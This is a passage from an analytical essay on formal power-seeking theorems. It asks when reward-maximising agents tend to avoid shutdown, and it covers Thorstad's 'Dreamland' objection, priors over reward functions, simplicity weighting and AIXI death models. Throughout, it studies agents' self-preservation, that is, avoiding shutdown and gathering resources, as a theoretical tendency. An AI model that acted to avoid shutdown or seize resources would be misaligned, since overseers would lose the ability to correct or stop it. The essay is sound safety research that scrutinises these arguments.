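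### A separate shutdown state for each configuration

We can model shutdown in general like death in Pac-Man, with a separate absorbing state for each configuration of the world. Suppose an agent can put the world in any of W configurations and keep it there, and can enter shutdown in any of them. Each configuration then provides two 1-cycles, one with the agent on and one with it off.

Swapping "on" and "off" in every configuration turns each set of 1-cycles into the other. Each set therefore contains a copy of the other, so the theorem applies in both directions. In every orbit, exactly as many reward functions favour ending up on as favour ending up off, so there is no longer a tendency to avoid shutdown forever.

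Optimal policies still tend to avoid immediate shutdown. If we draw the rewards independently from one continuous distribution, being off in the present configuration is best with probability 1/(2W), where W is the number of configurations. With ten configurations, this is 5%. An agent that prefers to be off usually has to bring the world into a different configuration before shutting down.

The even split depends on having equal numbers of on and off states. Suppose the agent can hold any of k patterns in memory indefinitely while it is on, and that shutdown erases the memory. There are then kW ways to stay on and only W ways to be off.

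A later theorem by Turner covers this case. It requires k permutations, each of which turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, and no two of which ever produce the same reward function. Given such permutations, at least k times as many members of every orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Here, each permutation swaps the off states with the on states for one memory pattern. No two produce the same reward function, because the best state after the swap shows which permutation we used. With three memory patterns, at least three times as many reward functions in every orbit favour staying on as favour shutting down.

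Whether the agent tends to avoid shutdown therefore depends on how much detail the modeller records about live and dead states. In Pac-Man, the dead states are the ones that do not change, and in the memory example there are more live states than dead ones.

### A world that runs on without the agent

The world keeps changing after an agent is switched off, so it is more realistic to model shutdown as a set of states in which every action has the same effect than as a single absorbing state. The RSD of a policy that leads to shutdown then depends on which of these states the world settles into.

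Suppose that after shutdown the world always settles into the same pattern, whatever state the agent left it in. Shutdown still leads to only one RSD, but that RSD may cover several states. In the eight-state world, for example, suppose the world alternates endlessly between two states after shutdown, such as day and night. This is not a 1-cycle, so Corollary 6.14 no longer applies. The full theorem still applies, because the agent can also alternate between two states in the left room, which provides the matching copy.

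With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is now best with probability 1/6, compared with 113/480 (about 0.235) when shutdown was a single state, because an average of two rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward.

If the final pattern does depend on the configuration at shutdown, we have to count the distinct patterns rather than the configurations. A hundred configurations that all lead to the same pattern give the agent one option, but if each leads to a different pattern and the agent can reach any of them before it is shut down, it has a hundred options. Its own shutdown may then be part of the best one.

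This model also allows rewards that depend only on the world and not on whether the agent is running. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on whether a room is tidy, and the room becomes untidy for good once nobody looks after it. If tidiness has the higher reward, staying on is strictly better, because the robot has to keep the room tidy. If untidiness has the higher reward, shutting down and staying on without tidying are equally good. If the room instead stayed as the robot left it, the robot could tidy up and then shut down without losing any reward, so it would have no reason to avoid shutdown.

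### Shutdown with a possible restart

People often switch a machine off intending to switch it on again. Suppose that in the eight-state world, at each step after shutdown, somebody returns the agent to the start with probability ρ. Shutdown is then no longer terminal, so "always in shutdown" is no longer an RSD. An agent that always chooses shutdown is off for 1/ρ steps on average, then spends one step at the start. In the long run, it is in shutdown for 1/(1 + ρ) of the time, which is about 99% if ρ is 0.01 and 50% if ρ is 1.

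When ρ is 1, repeated shutdown is another alternation between two states, so it is optimal with probability 1/6 if rewards are drawn uniformly. Cycling forever between shutdown and restart is still suboptimal for most reward functions.

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no need to avoid a single shutdown, because a shutdown it comes back from doesn't affect that average. To model this, we have to give the restarted agent its own start state, since a stationary policy would choose shutdown again if the agent returned to the original one. Both entering shutdown first and avoiding it are then average-optimal for every reward function. With a discount factor below 1, the agent loses some reward while it waits to restart, as it did in the state that was hard to leave.

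Turner mentions a game-playing agent that died on purpose before a level where points were harder to score. This makes sense if dying takes away a life and a little time but does not end the game.

The argument about restarts assumes that the same agent comes back with the same rewards, but operators often switch a system off to change it. If the restarted system pursues different rewards, the original policy no longer controls what happens, and the new system is part of the environment. For the original agent, the shutdown was final even though the machine is running again. This case therefore belongs with those in which the world keeps changing after shutdown, and the options it offers depend on what the modified system does.

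### A fixed shutdown reward of zero

The textbook convention of giving the end state a reward of zero changes the count. The proof of Corollary 6.14 swaps shutdown's reward with another state's, and we can't make that swap if shutdown's reward is fixed at zero.

Suppose the agent can choose between shutdown and n other 1-cycles, and every other RSD is an average of those n. We draw the n rewards independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero. Shutdown is best only if all n rewards are negative, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ:

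| Other 1-cycles | Shutdown's reward drawn like the rest | Shutdown's reward fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

In the eight-state world, the agent can also alternate in the left room, which lowers the probability from 1/8 to 3/32, or about 9.4%. This figure holds for every continuous distribution symmetric about zero.

So far, the convention of giving shutdown zero reward strengthens the argument that optimal policies avoid it, but this result depends entirely on the other rewards being distributed symmetrically around zero. If they are all positive, shutdown is never optimal, and if they are all negative, it always is, even with a million alternatives. Adding a constant to every reward, including shutdown's, doesn't change which policy is optimal, but adding it everywhere except at shutdown can switch the agent from always avoiding shutdown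 to always choosing it.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence in a different model. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on any computer, and a variant called AIμ that knows its environment from the start. In their model, the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more.

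They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to an absorbing state with reward zero, because no further rewards enter the sum once observations stop. If rewards are non-negative and some action has a non-zero value, AIμ therefore avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] thus changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

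Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, so nobody would have to specify in advance what should trigger its termination. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that it would be hard to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

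They also found that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, can't learn from its own death. Each time it survives a risky step, it shifts its belief towards an environment without that risk. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes approaches zero, whatever the true chance, although it may still believe that an action it never tries would kill it. Turner and colleagues' agent knows all the transition probabilities, so it can't make this mistake.

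Under average reward, Krakovna and Kramar's model amounts to the zero convention, because the agent receives shutdown's reward only once. Since they assume non-negative rewards, shutdown can tie for the best average but never be the only best choice.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

If having more states makes an option more likely to be optimal, designers could make shutdown attractive by adding states to it. Thorstad (2026) builds an objection on this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state world with a network he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

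Suppose the agent can also stay put in each of Dreamland's states. Three states are then enough for Dreamland to match either room step by step, so most reward functions favour Dreamland over the left room, and most favour it over the right room, at every discount factor. With four states, Dreamland's RSDs contain a copy of all the RSDs of both rooms together, so most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over staying out of it, at least under average reward.

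We can also calculate the share of reward functions for which the agent should enter. There are m + 3 reachable 1-cycles, and if we draw rewards independently from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Dreamland contains m of them, so its share would be m/(m + 3) if the agent couldn't alternate in the left room. That option makes the true share slightly lower. For uniform rewards, the shares are:

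| States in Dreamland | m/(m + 3) | Exact share entering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.769 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

With ten states, the agent enters Dreamland for about as many reward functions as it avoided shutdown for in the original world.

Thorstad makes one mistake about the original world, which does not affect the Dreamland argument. He uses the result about matching whole routes (Proposition 6.9) to rank the left room above shutdown at every discount factor, but the result doesn't cover that comparison. If seven states have reward 1 and one has reward 0, then at every discount factor between 0 and 1, shutdown is strictly better than the left room for two placements of the 0 (the left entry and the lower left state), and the left room is strictly better for only one (shutdown).

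Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat they identified has an easy remedy, since designers could teach their agents about Dreamland. If they reply instead that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. In that case, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier working paper, had already presented the problem and also objected that the counting argument relies on treating shutdown as one state among many.

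The remedy in the first answer would be of limited use because a Dreamland large enough to attract an agent under 97% of reward functions will also attract it when its operators want it to keep working. Designers would need a way to open Dreamland only when they wanted the agent to stop, and the agent might then have a reason to influence when it opened.

### Counting states that are nearly alike

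The second answer is more promising. To make it precise, suppose the reward of each Dreamland state is a common value C plus a small individual variation between −0.01 and 0.01. We draw C uniformly between 0 and 1, as we do the rewards in the rooms. However many states Dreamland has, the best reward among them is at most C + 0.01. The probability that entering is optimal is therefore at most 113/480 + 0.01, or about 0.245, which is hardly more than it would be with a single state.

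This restores the original result for Dreamland, but we can apply the same reasoning to the rooms. If a robot's reward function treats all the ways of standing in a room as nearly the same, those states should count as nearly one too. The following shares all come from independent uniform draws and differ only in which states have rewards of their own:

| Rewards drawn separately for | Share favouring shutdown or Dreamland |
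|---|---|
| The two rooms together, and shutdown | 0.500 |
| Each room, and shutdown | 0.333 |
| Each state in the rooms, and shutdown | 0.235 |
| Each state in the rooms, and each of ten states in Dreamland | 0.765 |

The physical situation could be the same in all four rows. A modeller could split ordinary shutdown into ten states by recording what remained in the agent's memory when the power went off, or just as easily ignore those differences. The theorem holds for any list of states but does not include a rule for choosing one.

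Rewards with a common component don't contradict the theorem. Permuting a distribution in which Dreamland's rewards share a component gives other distributions in which a mixture of Dreamland and room states share it. With four or more states in Dreamland, at least as many members of this orbit favour entering as favour staying out, even though the original distribution favours staying out. The example is a reason to doubt that every member of the orbit deserves equal weight.

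I think Thorstad is right that one can't trust the count of states for shutdown and then dismiss it for Dreamland. One could still defend the original conclusion by arguing that the outcomes an active agent can bring about differ more, in ways that rewards are likely to depend on, than the states it could be in after shutdown. This is plausible for many real tasks, but the conclusion would then rest on a claim about rewards rather than on the number of states.

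### From avoiding shutdown to seeking resources

Thorstad has another objection, which he calls premise shifting, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on how to model shutdown. The argument that AI could be catastrophic depends on the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some aims far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In his view, the theorem at best supports a different claim, that an agent already pursuing such aims would resist being switched off. That claim would help answer someone who proposes simply switching off a dangerous system, but it gives no reason to expect the system to be dangerous.

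Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. Turner's dissertation adds an informal argument, which he labels speculation. He compares the terminal states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months to those it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The second set should be much larger, so he expects optimal policies to seek nearly all available resources.

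Suppose the larger budget makes ten times as many terminal states reachable, including all those the smaller budget can reach. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution and only the terminal states matter, the best terminal state requires the larger budget for nine tenths of reward functions. But this result again comes from counting states, so it depends on how finely the modeller divides them. If most of the additional states differ only in details that the reward function ignores, the extra money gains the agent little. The calculation also leaves out anyone who might lose the money.

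Thorstad considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is that an agent that keeps its options open will need resources and will want to stop people from closing those options off. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people could also remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agent seeks POWER in the technical sense. But POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent could want to be well placed to benefit humanity or save the whales. In the 2024 paper, he adds that an agent that regards shutdown as best could even seek power by shutting itself down. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' definition, under which shutdown has the highest possible POWER if the only reward function considered gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state.

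The eight-state world supports his objection. The agent there avoids shutdown by walking into a room, which affects nobody, whereas Russell's coffee robot avoids it by disabling a person. This difference comes from the transitions the modeller wrote.

Thorstad also stresses that wanting something differs from being willing to do anything to get it. He hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank. An agent that maximises average reward will accept any one-off loss of reward to reach a slightly better cycle, so in this respect the model describes a more extreme agent than he has in mind. A lasting harm, however, can lower the agent's average reward. If people remain disempowered, they are disempowered in every state the agent keeps returning to, and if the reward function gives those states lower rewards, the average is lower for as long as the situation lasts.

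## Which reward functions are counted, and with what weight

Every count so far gives each permutation of a reward function the same weight. The conclusion about shutdown depends on that choice as much as on the model of shutdown. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- For any reward function, at least as many permutations strictly favour avoiding shutdown as strictly favour shutdown.
- If we draw a reward function from some stated probability distribution (a prior), it will probably favour avoiding shutdown.
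- An agent that somebody actually builds will probably have goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

Corollary 6.14 proves the claim about permutations if the agent can reach another 1-cycle with certainty. The claim about a prior follows only if the prior doesn't put too much extra weight on the permutations that favour shutdown. To say anything about a real agent, we would also need to know that the prior describes how the agent got its goals.

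### Independent rewards

The theory began with *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which considered only deterministic worlds and used a prior that draws each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. It proved that if the agent can reach n 1-cycles, and every non-dominated way of behaving ends in one of them, then each 1-cycle is equally likely to be the best as γ approaches 1. A set of k of these 1-cycles therefore contains the best one with probability k/n.

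Turner and colleagues' main example was a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can stay in any of eleven states, so for 10/11 of reward functions it should avoid the one that represents shutdown. They imagined a sceptic who produces a reward function that favours this state and concludes that there is no objective basis for saying that agents generally avoid it. The 10/11 figure is a fair answer, since one counterexample doesn't show how common counterexamples are.

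In 2020, Turner extended this approach to discount factors below 1 by looking for symmetries in the transition graph. If the choices after going right contain a copy of the choices after going left, going right is at least as likely to be optimal. If they contain two separate copies, it is at least twice as likely. He still drew all the rewards independently from one distribution.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they could prove little of interest without some assumption of this kind. A tailored distribution over reward functions can make any action likely to be optimal, for example by giving shutdown the highest reward with 99% probability.

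### From one prior to every orbit

The argument doesn't depend on the rewards being independent. It works because the distribution of rewards is exchangeable, meaning that permuting the states leaves it unchanged. For example, if we add the same random bonus to every state's reward, the rewards are no longer independent, but each of the eleven states is still equally likely to have the highest one.

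Choosing uniformly at random from the orbit of one reward function also gives an exchangeable distribution. Conversely, every exchangeable prior is a mixture of such distributions, because once we know which rewards occur, every way of assigning them to states is equally likely. For individual reward functions, the orbit theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that, under every exchangeable prior, a reward function is at least as likely to strictly favour the larger of two matched sets as to strictly favour the smaller.

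This is much more general than the original assumption. It covers sparse rewards, rewards that take only a few values, and rewards that depend on one another, and the final proof also allows random transitions. The theorem can start from a lopsided distribution, such as a belief that designers will probably reward clean rooms, but it then compares all the permutations of that distribution.

In exchange, the guaranteed share fell from, for example, 10/11 to one half of the untied cases. If all eleven rewards in the grid differ, the earlier bound of 1/n for a single 1-cycle gives 10/11 again.

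The orbit theorem doesn't establish how likely each reward function in an orbit is to arise in practice. Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others, and they point out that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which isn't reflected in the count. Even so, they think it may be hard to specify the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

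They had already given a similar warning with their 1-cycle argument in 2019. If random reward functions tend to make an agent resist deactivation, designers need a specific reason to think that their own reward functions won't. They weren't worried that people would build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. Their reasoning treats the count as a default that evidence can overturn, so we need to know how much evidence that would take.

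### How much extra weight reverses the majority

Suppose an agent can choose among four terminal states, one of which is shutdown, and all four have different rewards. There are 24 permutations of the rewards among the states, and six of them give shutdown the highest reward. If all 24 are equally likely, shutdown is optimal with probability 25%.

Now suppose our prior puts 60% of the probability on those six permutations (10% each) and 40% on the other eighteen (about 2.2% each). Shutdown is then optimal with probability 60%, even though the count is still eighteen to six against it and the orbit theorem is still true.

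In general, suppose there are n terminal states with different rewards, and each permutation that favours shutdown is w times as likely as each one that doesn't. Shutdown is then optimal with probability

w/(w + n − 1)

This exceeds one half when w is greater than n − 1. We can also express the threshold in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the relative weight of the permutations that favour shutdown:

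| Terminal states | Share favouring shutdown with equal weights | Extra weight needed to break even | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 3 times | 1.6 |
| 11 | 9.1% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 times | 10.0 |

Multiplying the number of alternatives by ten adds only about 3.3 bits to the threshold. A designer with some skill who aims to make shutdown the best outcome could easily supply ten bits, which is enough to offset a count of about a thousand to one. Such a count is therefore strong evidence about an arbitrary reward function but weak evidence about one that someone chose with shutdown in mind.

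Designers rarely want shutdown to be the best outcome. If they want coffee, they will give the highest reward to a state with coffee in it, and shutdown will be optimal even less often than the count of reward functions suggests. Knowing that designers try to choose good rewards can raise or lower the probability that shutdown is optimal, depending on whether they think about shutdown at all and whether the objective they write down does what they hoped.

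### Simple reward functions

One natural way to weight reward functions is by simplicity. Somebody who specifies a reward function for a world with a trillion states will write a short rule rather than choose a trillion unrelated numbers. Most permutations of the resulting rewards will have no short description.

Let K(R) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the reward function R. A simplicity prior gives R a weight proportional to 2^(−K(R)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

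Suppose an involution φ swaps shutdown with another 1-cycle. We can compute the swapped reward function φ·R by running the shortest program for R and then applying φ. If the instructions for applying φ take c bits,

K(φ·R) ≤ K(R) + c

The weight of φ·R is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the weight of R. By the pairing argument behind the theorem, each reward function that strictly favours shutdown has its own partner that strictly favours ending up elsewhere. Adding up the weights gives

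P(ending elsewhere is better) ≥ 2^(−c) · P(shutdown is better)

If c is 10, this bound allows shutdown to be about a thousand times as likely to win as to lose. But if the swap is easy to describe, the bound does rule out a simplicity prior that puts weight on shutdown and almost none on the alternatives. Turner similarly wrote that simplicity priors give a non-negligible probability to reward functions for which seeking power is optimal. This is much weaker than claiming that the probability is high.

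One might hope that having many alternatives would strengthen the bound. In an online discussion of the theorem, one participant argued that each reward function on the losing side has N partners on the winning side, each only slightly more complex. Another pointed out that a program also has to specify which of the N partners it computes, and this takes about log₂ N bits. Each partner's guaranteed weight then falls by a factor of N, so the total is

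N · 2^(−(c + log₂ N)) = 2^(−c)

Having a million partners therefore guarantees no more than having one. The first participant accepted the correction but thought the true probabilities were probably better than the bound. That may be right, but it needs an argument about which reward functions are simple.

The constant c may also be large. If the program has to compute the swap from the structure of the world, it may need to contain a description of the whole world. Even naming two arbitrary states out of a trillion takes about 40 bits each, and those 80 bits reduce the guaranteed weight by a factor of about 10²⁴. The bound still holds, but it is too weak to be useful.

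The result is sensitive to small differences in rule length. Suppose the reward function gives 1 to one of the four terminal states and 0 to the others. If the rule "reward shutdown" is one bit shorter than each of the other three rules, shutdown is optimal with probability 2/5. If it is two bits shorter, the probability is 4/7, and if it is four bits shorter, 16/19, or about 84%. If it is longer than the others, the probability falls below 1/4. These lengths depend on the programming language, and the transition graph does not determine them.

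The simplest reward function gives every state the same reward, which makes every policy optimal. A strong preference for simplicity therefore puts a lot of weight on ties, which the definition of "most" leaves out.

When a critic raised simplicity priors, Turner replied that his definitions of POWER and optimality probability accept any distribution over reward functions, including a simplicity prior. He is right, and in principle we could calculate the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal under such a prior directly. But the orbit theorem applies to a simplicity prior only by comparing all its permutations, many of which assign high probability to complicated reward functions and low probability to simple ones. Avoiding shutdown may be more likely to be optimal under most of the permuted priors even if it isn't under the original.

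### Rewards based on features

In practice, designers reward features that an agent can observe, such as points, dots eaten or goals scored. Turner accepted that a designer would not realistically specify some permutations of such rewards, and asked when the theorem would still hold if rewards had to be based on features.

He used a small gridworld. From the start, the agent can go left or right, reaching a blank state either way. From the left blank state it can go on to a triangle, and from the right one to a circle or a star. It can stay in any of these five states forever.

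If the five all have different rewards, going right is better for three fifths of the permutations of those rewards. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. A designer chooses a weight for each of the three shapes, and the blank states give 0. If the three weights differ and at least one is positive, the agent should go to the shape with the highest weight. That shape is on the right in four of the six permutations of the weights, so the share rises to two thirds. If all three weights are negative, the agent should settle in a blank state, and the two directions tie.

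Restricting the rewards can therefore strengthen the tendency, but it can also weaken it. Turner mentions a feature for which equal numbers of objectives favour survival and death, although the ratio could be a thousand to one or more if every state had its own reward. For example, if the reward depends only on whether the agent is on or off, "on" is better in one of the two permutations and "off" in the other, however many states there are.

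He then tried coordinates as features, so an agent at (x, y) gets reward ax + by for some weights a and b. In one map, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and from there to further points. Whenever going up is strictly best, swapping a and b makes going right strictly best. The theorem's conclusion therefore also holds for these rewards.

The symmetry breaks on a different map, where going left takes the agent through (−1, 0) to the terminal point (−1, −1), and going right takes it through (1, 0) to (1, 1). If a is 1 and b is 2, the best point is on the right, with a reward of 3, and it stays there if the weights are swapped. If a is −1 and b is −2, the best point is on the left, also with a reward of 3, and again swapping the weights doesn't move it. All the reward functions in the first orbit favour going right and all those in the second favour going left,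 so neither direction has a majority in every orbit.

The second map is geometrically symmetric, but the mirror image of a point on the left has the opposite signs, and swapping two weights can't change their signs. If designers were as likely to choose (−a, −b) as (a, b), going left and going right would be equally likely to be optimal, but if they chose only positive weights, going right would always be optimal.

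Turner gives a sufficient condition for the theorem to carry over. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the original features and then swapping the features. The shapes meet this condition when we swap the triangle with the circle, but the coordinates in the second map do not.

More generally, the pairing argument works within any restricted list of plausible reward functions if, for each reward function on the list that favours the smaller set, the swapped reward function is also on the list. As usual, different reward functions must have different partners. Removing even one partner can break the guarantee, and adding reward functions that favour the smaller set makes the condition harder to satisfy. Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible rewards are an example of a restricted list.

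Turner also applied the idea informally to the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose a training process rewards a program for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If any weight is positive, he expects the program to learn to gather that resource, which usually requires staying alive. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no incentive to avoid losing. If all the weights are zero, it learns nothing and soon loses. The conclusion depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose. Positive weights are a reasonable assumption because people who write rewards for StarCraft usually want the program to win, but that assumption is based on what we know about designers, not on counting permutations.

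### Rewards for whole histories

So far, each reward has depended on the agent's current state. Turner also considered agents that assign a value to an entire history, and found that the tendency to survive can then become much stronger or disappear.

Suppose an agent makes ten moves, with two actions available at each. Its first move takes it either to shutdown or to a live state, x. If it avoids shutdown, it can choose at each later step whether to be in x or in another live state, y. After shutdown, it still formally has two actions, but neither has any effect.

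If the agent's utility depends on both its actions and its observations, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories after shutdown, one for each sequence of ineffective actions, and another 512 in which it stays on. We can pair the two groups one to one, so exactly as many permutations favour shutdown as favour staying on.

If the utility depends only on what the agent observes, all 512 histories after shutdown look the same. The 512 live histories still differ from one another:

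| Utility or reward depends on | Options after shutdown | Options after staying on | Share favouring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history of actions and observations | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Whole history of observations | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| Long-run average reward of states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

These shares assume that all the options have different utilities. In the last row, the agent keeps moving forever and every state has a different reward. Alternating between x and y is dominated, so only two options can be strictly best if the agent stays on.

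Turner summarised the pattern as no tendency for utilities over action-observation histories, a strong tendency for utilities over observation histories, and a moderate tendency for rewards over states. The last two differ because the number of observation histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of states stays the same. With twenty moves instead of ten, the share in the second row becomes 524,288/524,289, while the share in the last row remains 2/3.

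The even split in the first row depends on letting the agent choose among ineffective actions after it has been shut down. If we assume that a switched-off agent takes no actions, there is only one history after shutdown and the share becomes 512/513 again. Few designers would care which ineffective actions an agent takes after shutdown, so a utility function that distinguishes between them seems contrived, but giving an unrelated value to each of 512 observation histories is hardly more natural. Both rows describe objectives with no pattern, and they lead to opposite results.

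### Thorstad's objection that permutations are inert

Thorstad accepts the count for the eight-state world but denies that it tells us much about how an agent will behave. He imagines an agent with these values:

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The values belong, in order, to shutdown, the start, the three states of the left room and the three states of the right room, with each room's entry first. Shutdown has the highest value, so the agent shuts itself down. If we swapped shutdown's 3 with the 1 at the upper right, the agent would go right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so Thorstad calls facts about its permuted values "motivationally inert".

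The orbit of this reward function has 1,680 members. Under average reward, they divide as follows:

| Result | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown is strictly better | 1,210 | 72.0% |
| Shutdown is strictly better | 321 | 19.1% |
| Shutdown ties for best | 149 | 8.9% |

Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make this count relevant is to read it as a claim about luck. On this reading, the agent seems lucky to have values that favour shutdown, because it could easily have had one of the 1,210 permutations that don't. If its designers had built or trained it slightly differently, perhaps it would have. We should then expect many agents of this kind to avoid shutdown.

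He replies with an analogy in which he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. He says that he avoids them by more than luck, since his upbringing and moral learning shaped what he cares about.

Adding more possible crimes raises the share of permutations that favour crime, but nobody would conclude that it makes him more likely to become a criminal. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he might value the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime would then have the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations, the same share that favoured avoiding shutdown in the earlier example. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99%.

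The analogy shows that a large number of permutations is compatible with a tiny probability. It works because we already know a lot about how people acquire values, and that process shapes their attitudes to helping and robbing very differently. How training shapes an AI agent's goals, however, is the point in dispute. Thorstad argues that an intelligent agent with decent training data would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This claim about training needs its own evidence, as does the opposite claim.

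He offers some evidence in his discussion of badly specified goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a model trained on a great deal of human writing won't treat an instruction as a bare reward function. But the question was hypothetical, so the answer is weaker evidence of what the model would do when acting over many steps.

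Thorstad also accepts that training sometimes produces goals nobody intended. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests in levels with plenty of keys. He replies that such examples involve very simple systems and that broader training should make these mistakes rarer and less extreme. If so, the training process puts much more weight on some permutations than on others, and we can't learn which ones from the count alone.

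### Goals that training can redirect

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered the charge of inertness. They consider any decision-making procedure with an adjustable parameter, whether or not it chooses optimally. For example, suppose option A leads to one outcome and option B gives a choice of two others. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and an optimal agent strictly prefers B in four of them.

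They show that similar majorities exist for procedures that make mistakes, provided that permuting the parameter redirects the choice in the right way. A training process can be such a procedure. Its parameter might be the weights in the StarCraft reward, and its result a trained program that gathers one resource or another. The permuted weights are then real alternatives, because a designer could enter them and get a different program.

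This helps answer Thorstad's claim that the permutations don't bear on how an agent might have turned out. It also removes the assumption that the agent is optimal. But it doesn't show that designers choose the weights in a way that treats all permutations alike. We still need to know how likely each parameter setting is, just as we needed to know how likely each reward function was.

### Random desires instead of permutations

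Philosophers have also tried to test instrumental convergence without counting permutations of a reward function. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we should expect an agent to choose if we are uncertain about its desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave the agent more choices later, as well as biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping the agent's present desires.

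This broadly agrees with the theorem about larger sets of cycles, but Gallow draws a more modest conclusion. Thorstad reports that Gallow shows that three constraints on what we assume about an agent's desires leave few goals that count as instrumentally convergent. We can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling sense unless we assume more about their nature and motives. Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options open from a bias towards maximizing the chance that they stay open. For instance, an agent might choose the room with more exits without trying to disable everyone who could lock a door.

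Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) also uses an abstract decision-theoretic model. Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He doubts that the claim helps us predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

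Turner and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap. It ranks two sets of RSDs only if one contains a copy of the other, and for many pairs neither does. For those pairs, an agent's goals may determine both which option is best and which one we should describe as leaving the agent more power.

### Turner's later view of reward

Turner's assessment changed. In 2021, he wrote that the theory was beginning to explain why it is hard by default to give AI systems the goals we intend, and why failure might be catastrophic. When he later studied feature-based rewards, he called it unrealistic to assume that designers might specify every permutation. He still thought that designers' methods of specifying objectives were flexible enough to make the swapped reward functions plausible too, and that the results would therefore hold where they mattered.

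In a warning he has since added to several of his posts on the subject, he says they wrongly treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He argues that in many training methods, a reward works more like a learning rate that controls how strongly each piece of data changes the network. Training with a reward for coffee may produce an agent that pursues coffee, or one that pursues something else that accompanied coffee during training.

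On this view, even a perfect prior over the reward functions that designers use wouldn't be enough to calculate the probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown. We would also need to know which goals each reward function tends to produce in the agent, and whether it pursues them consistently enough for a theorem about optimal policies to apply.

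## Random transitions and inexact symmetry

The count of reward functions also depends on how regular the world is. The theorem about larger sets of cycles allows random transitions but requires D to contain an exact copy of D′, so an RSD with shares of 0.51 and 0.49 can't be a copy of one with shares of 0.5 and 0.5.

### Every probability has to match

In a deterministic world, an agent following a cycle of k states spends 1/k of its time in each in the long run, so any two cycles of the same length with no states in common match. With random transitions, the shares of time can be any numbers that add up to 1, and changing a single transition probability can alter several of them.

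The match can still be exact if the randomness is regular. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a lobby, from which the agent must go on to one of two other rooms. It can't leave a room once inside. The lobby and the rooms each have a lamp, and at every step a fair coin decides whether the lamp is on. No transition is certain, but in the long run the agent spends half its time with the lamp on, whichever room it is in. Swapping the left room with one of the right-hand rooms, with their lamp states matched, therefore turns the left room's long-run outcome into an exact copy of the other's, so most reward functions favour the right door. If we draw the rewards independently from one continuous distribution, the right door is best with probability 2/3.

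Ofer, the critic who argued with Turner about one-way streets and vases, had asked for an example where the theorems apply even though every transition is random. The lamp world is such an example. His later claim that the theorems generally don't apply when transitions are random is therefore too strong if he meant that they can't apply.

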